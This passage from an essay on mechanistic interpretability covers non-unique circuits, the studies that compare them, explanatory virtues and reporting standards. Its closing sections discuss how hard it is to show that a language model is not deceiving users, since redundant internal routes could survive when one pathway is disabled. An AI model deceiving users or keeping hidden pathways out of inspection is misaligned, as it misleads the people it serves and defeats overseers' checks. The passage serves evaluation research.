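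Explanations that identify circuits in different parts of a network can be compatible. Suppose a network calculates *x*₁ + *x*₂ twice, in neurons P and Q, and adds the larger of the two values to *x*₃. Deleting either neuron alone leaves the outputs unchanged. Two researchers could therefore find different circuits, one containing P and the other Q, that each reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Each researcher would be right that their neuron carries the sum, but wrong to claim that the network relies only on that neuron.

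Some swaps would not reveal the mistake. If we run (1, 2, 3) and insert P's value from (4, 5, 7), the larger value is 9 and the output is 12, just as it would be if P worked alone. The opposite swap does reveal it. We run (4, 5, 7) and insert P's value of 3 from (1, 2, 3). If P worked alone, the output would be 3 + 7 = 10, but Q still holds 9, so the output remains 16.

Recent work on language models contains evidence for both equivalents and rivals. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should write "D". The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one kind of word generally also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most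 of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small models that followed two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the rules.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 small and the task with Juana and Kristi. European law requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach their decisions, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts. The study covered 15,840 combinations of reasonable settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit large enough to describe. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about how large it was and which layers mattered most. Pairs of statements differed 73.2 per cent of the time. In the most common statement, the early layers mattered most, and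 in the second most common, the late layers did.

Much of this disagreement concerns the size of the circuit, which depends partly on the analyst's settings. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers mattered most, the statements still differed in 27.1 per cent of pairs, which is a lot. The circuits also agreed hardly more than chance in what they did, so they were not interchangeable. The two studies do not contradict each other, because Mahale varied many settings and Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied the words. The model's confidence in its answer also seems to matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when confidence is low and less common when it is high.

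### Why the limits must come from elsewhere

A more flexible alignment map can produce every fit that a less flexible one can, and usually more. Researchers therefore need some reason besides the number of successful swaps to prefer the less flexible map.

If evidence about how networks store information gives researchers good grounds for thinking that a value lies along a straight direction, they can restrict the map to rotations. They can also repeat the search on an untrained network, test the map on names that weren't used to fit it, or delete the part and see whether the network still does the task. Each of these checks has exposed a faulty explanation that scored well on swaps.

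The weaker constraint needs this addition too. It requires dependencies *in the system*, but in the untrained Pythia models, the dependency on who gave the mango came largely from the map. A defender of the constraint should therefore count an assignment as correspondence only if there is independent evidence that the dependency does not come from the map.

### Choosing by explanatory virtues

If several explanations survive these checks, researchers need further grounds for choosing between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on several traditions in the philosophy of science to propose a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. Among explanations that meet their four conditions for mechanistic interpretability, they give most weight to simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness, which is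 success on data not used to make the explanation.

The physicist David Deutsch introduced the last idea. An explanation is hard to vary if we cannot easily adjust it to fit whatever we observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as a local maximum of

*hv*(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that explanation *E* gives to the observed data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. Suppose an explanation gives the data a probability of 1/8 and takes 10 bits to state. Using logarithms to base 2, its score is −3 − 10 = −13. A patch that raises the probability to 1/2 but adds 5 bits lowers the score to −16, so we should reject it. If the patch added only one bit, the score would rise to −12, and the original explanation was too easy to improve.

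They apply the framework to four methods:

| Method | In its favour | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar inputs or activations | Simple and testable | Gives no causes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Aim for both accuracy and simplicity | Some features barely affect the output, so researchers can adjust them freely |
| Circuits | Causal and testable | Rarely connected to each other or to general laws |
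| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity together | Not yet practical for much larger models |

A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee that the network will get at least a certain share of its answers right. Running the network on every input could also prove this, but that proof would be enormous. A good explanation shortens the proof without weakening the guarantee much. This gives researchers a way to favor explanations that leave out irrelevant details, which a complete record of the network's calculation would include.

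The virtues help with some of the cases above. A map that fails on new names is not fruitful, and a very flexible map is easy to vary, because researchers could have fitted it to a different algorithm just as well. The virtues help less with the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron in a circuit is a reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not identify a single best explanation. It is also unclear why a simpler explanation of a network would be more likely to be true, since training does not always produce simple networks. Simplicity may often be an epistemic constraint, a reason to prefer one of two accurate explanations because people can use it.

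### What a researcher should report

No single score is enough, so under the weaker constraint researchers should state what they tested. The table shows how they might do this for GPT-2 and the three numbers.

| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| The question answered | Does layer 7 add *x*₁ and *x*₂ before it adds *x*₃? |
| The parts named | A 256-dimensional part of the layer's activations, which the researchers found with a rotation |
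| The interventions tried | Swapping that part between pairs of inputs |
| The range of inputs | The 1,000 sums of three numbers from 1 to 10 |
| The error left over | The share of swaps that the algorithm predicts wrongly |
| The simplifications made | One algorithm for every input, although the layer may treat inputs differently |

The entry for the parts should state how flexible the alignment map was, since a score of 100 per cent is weak evidence if the map could have fitted anything. The entry for the interventions should state how researchers disabled the rest of the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's apparent accuracy could rise by up to 85 percentage points if they kept all the outgoing connections of its components instead of only the ones they had selected.

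Joshi and colleagues would also report the "equivalence class", the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For example, a researcher who had tried only the swap between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) should report that the network might add either pair first.

### From one behaviour to a safety claim

To support the claim that a certain circuit helps a model choose between "Juana" and "Kristi", a researcher needs to find one route through the network and test it on one kind of sentence. She needs much more evidence to claim that the model is not deceiving its users, because she has to rule out every route to a deliberately misleading answer in every kind of conversation the model will have.

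Testing outputs alone provides limited evidence that a model is not deceptive. If a researcher checks 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no deception, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At a million conversations a day, that still allows nearly 1,000 deceptive ones. The estimate also applies only to conversations like the ones she sampled.

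Looking inside the network may help her find a mechanism that would mislead users in situations she has not tried. But she also has to consider mechanisms she has not found. If a network had two routes to a deceptive answer, like neurons P and Q, she could disable one without stopping the deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an analysis may identify one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. It adds that most methods for finding circuits explain a single token (a word or piece of a word), whereas a deception may develop over a long conversation.

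As Joshi and colleagues pointed out about refusal, an intervention shows only what happens under the conditions tested. A researcher who finds a direction that affects how often a model lies in sales conversations can report that result with its range and error, but the result would not justify saying that the model is honest when it gives medical advice or writes code.
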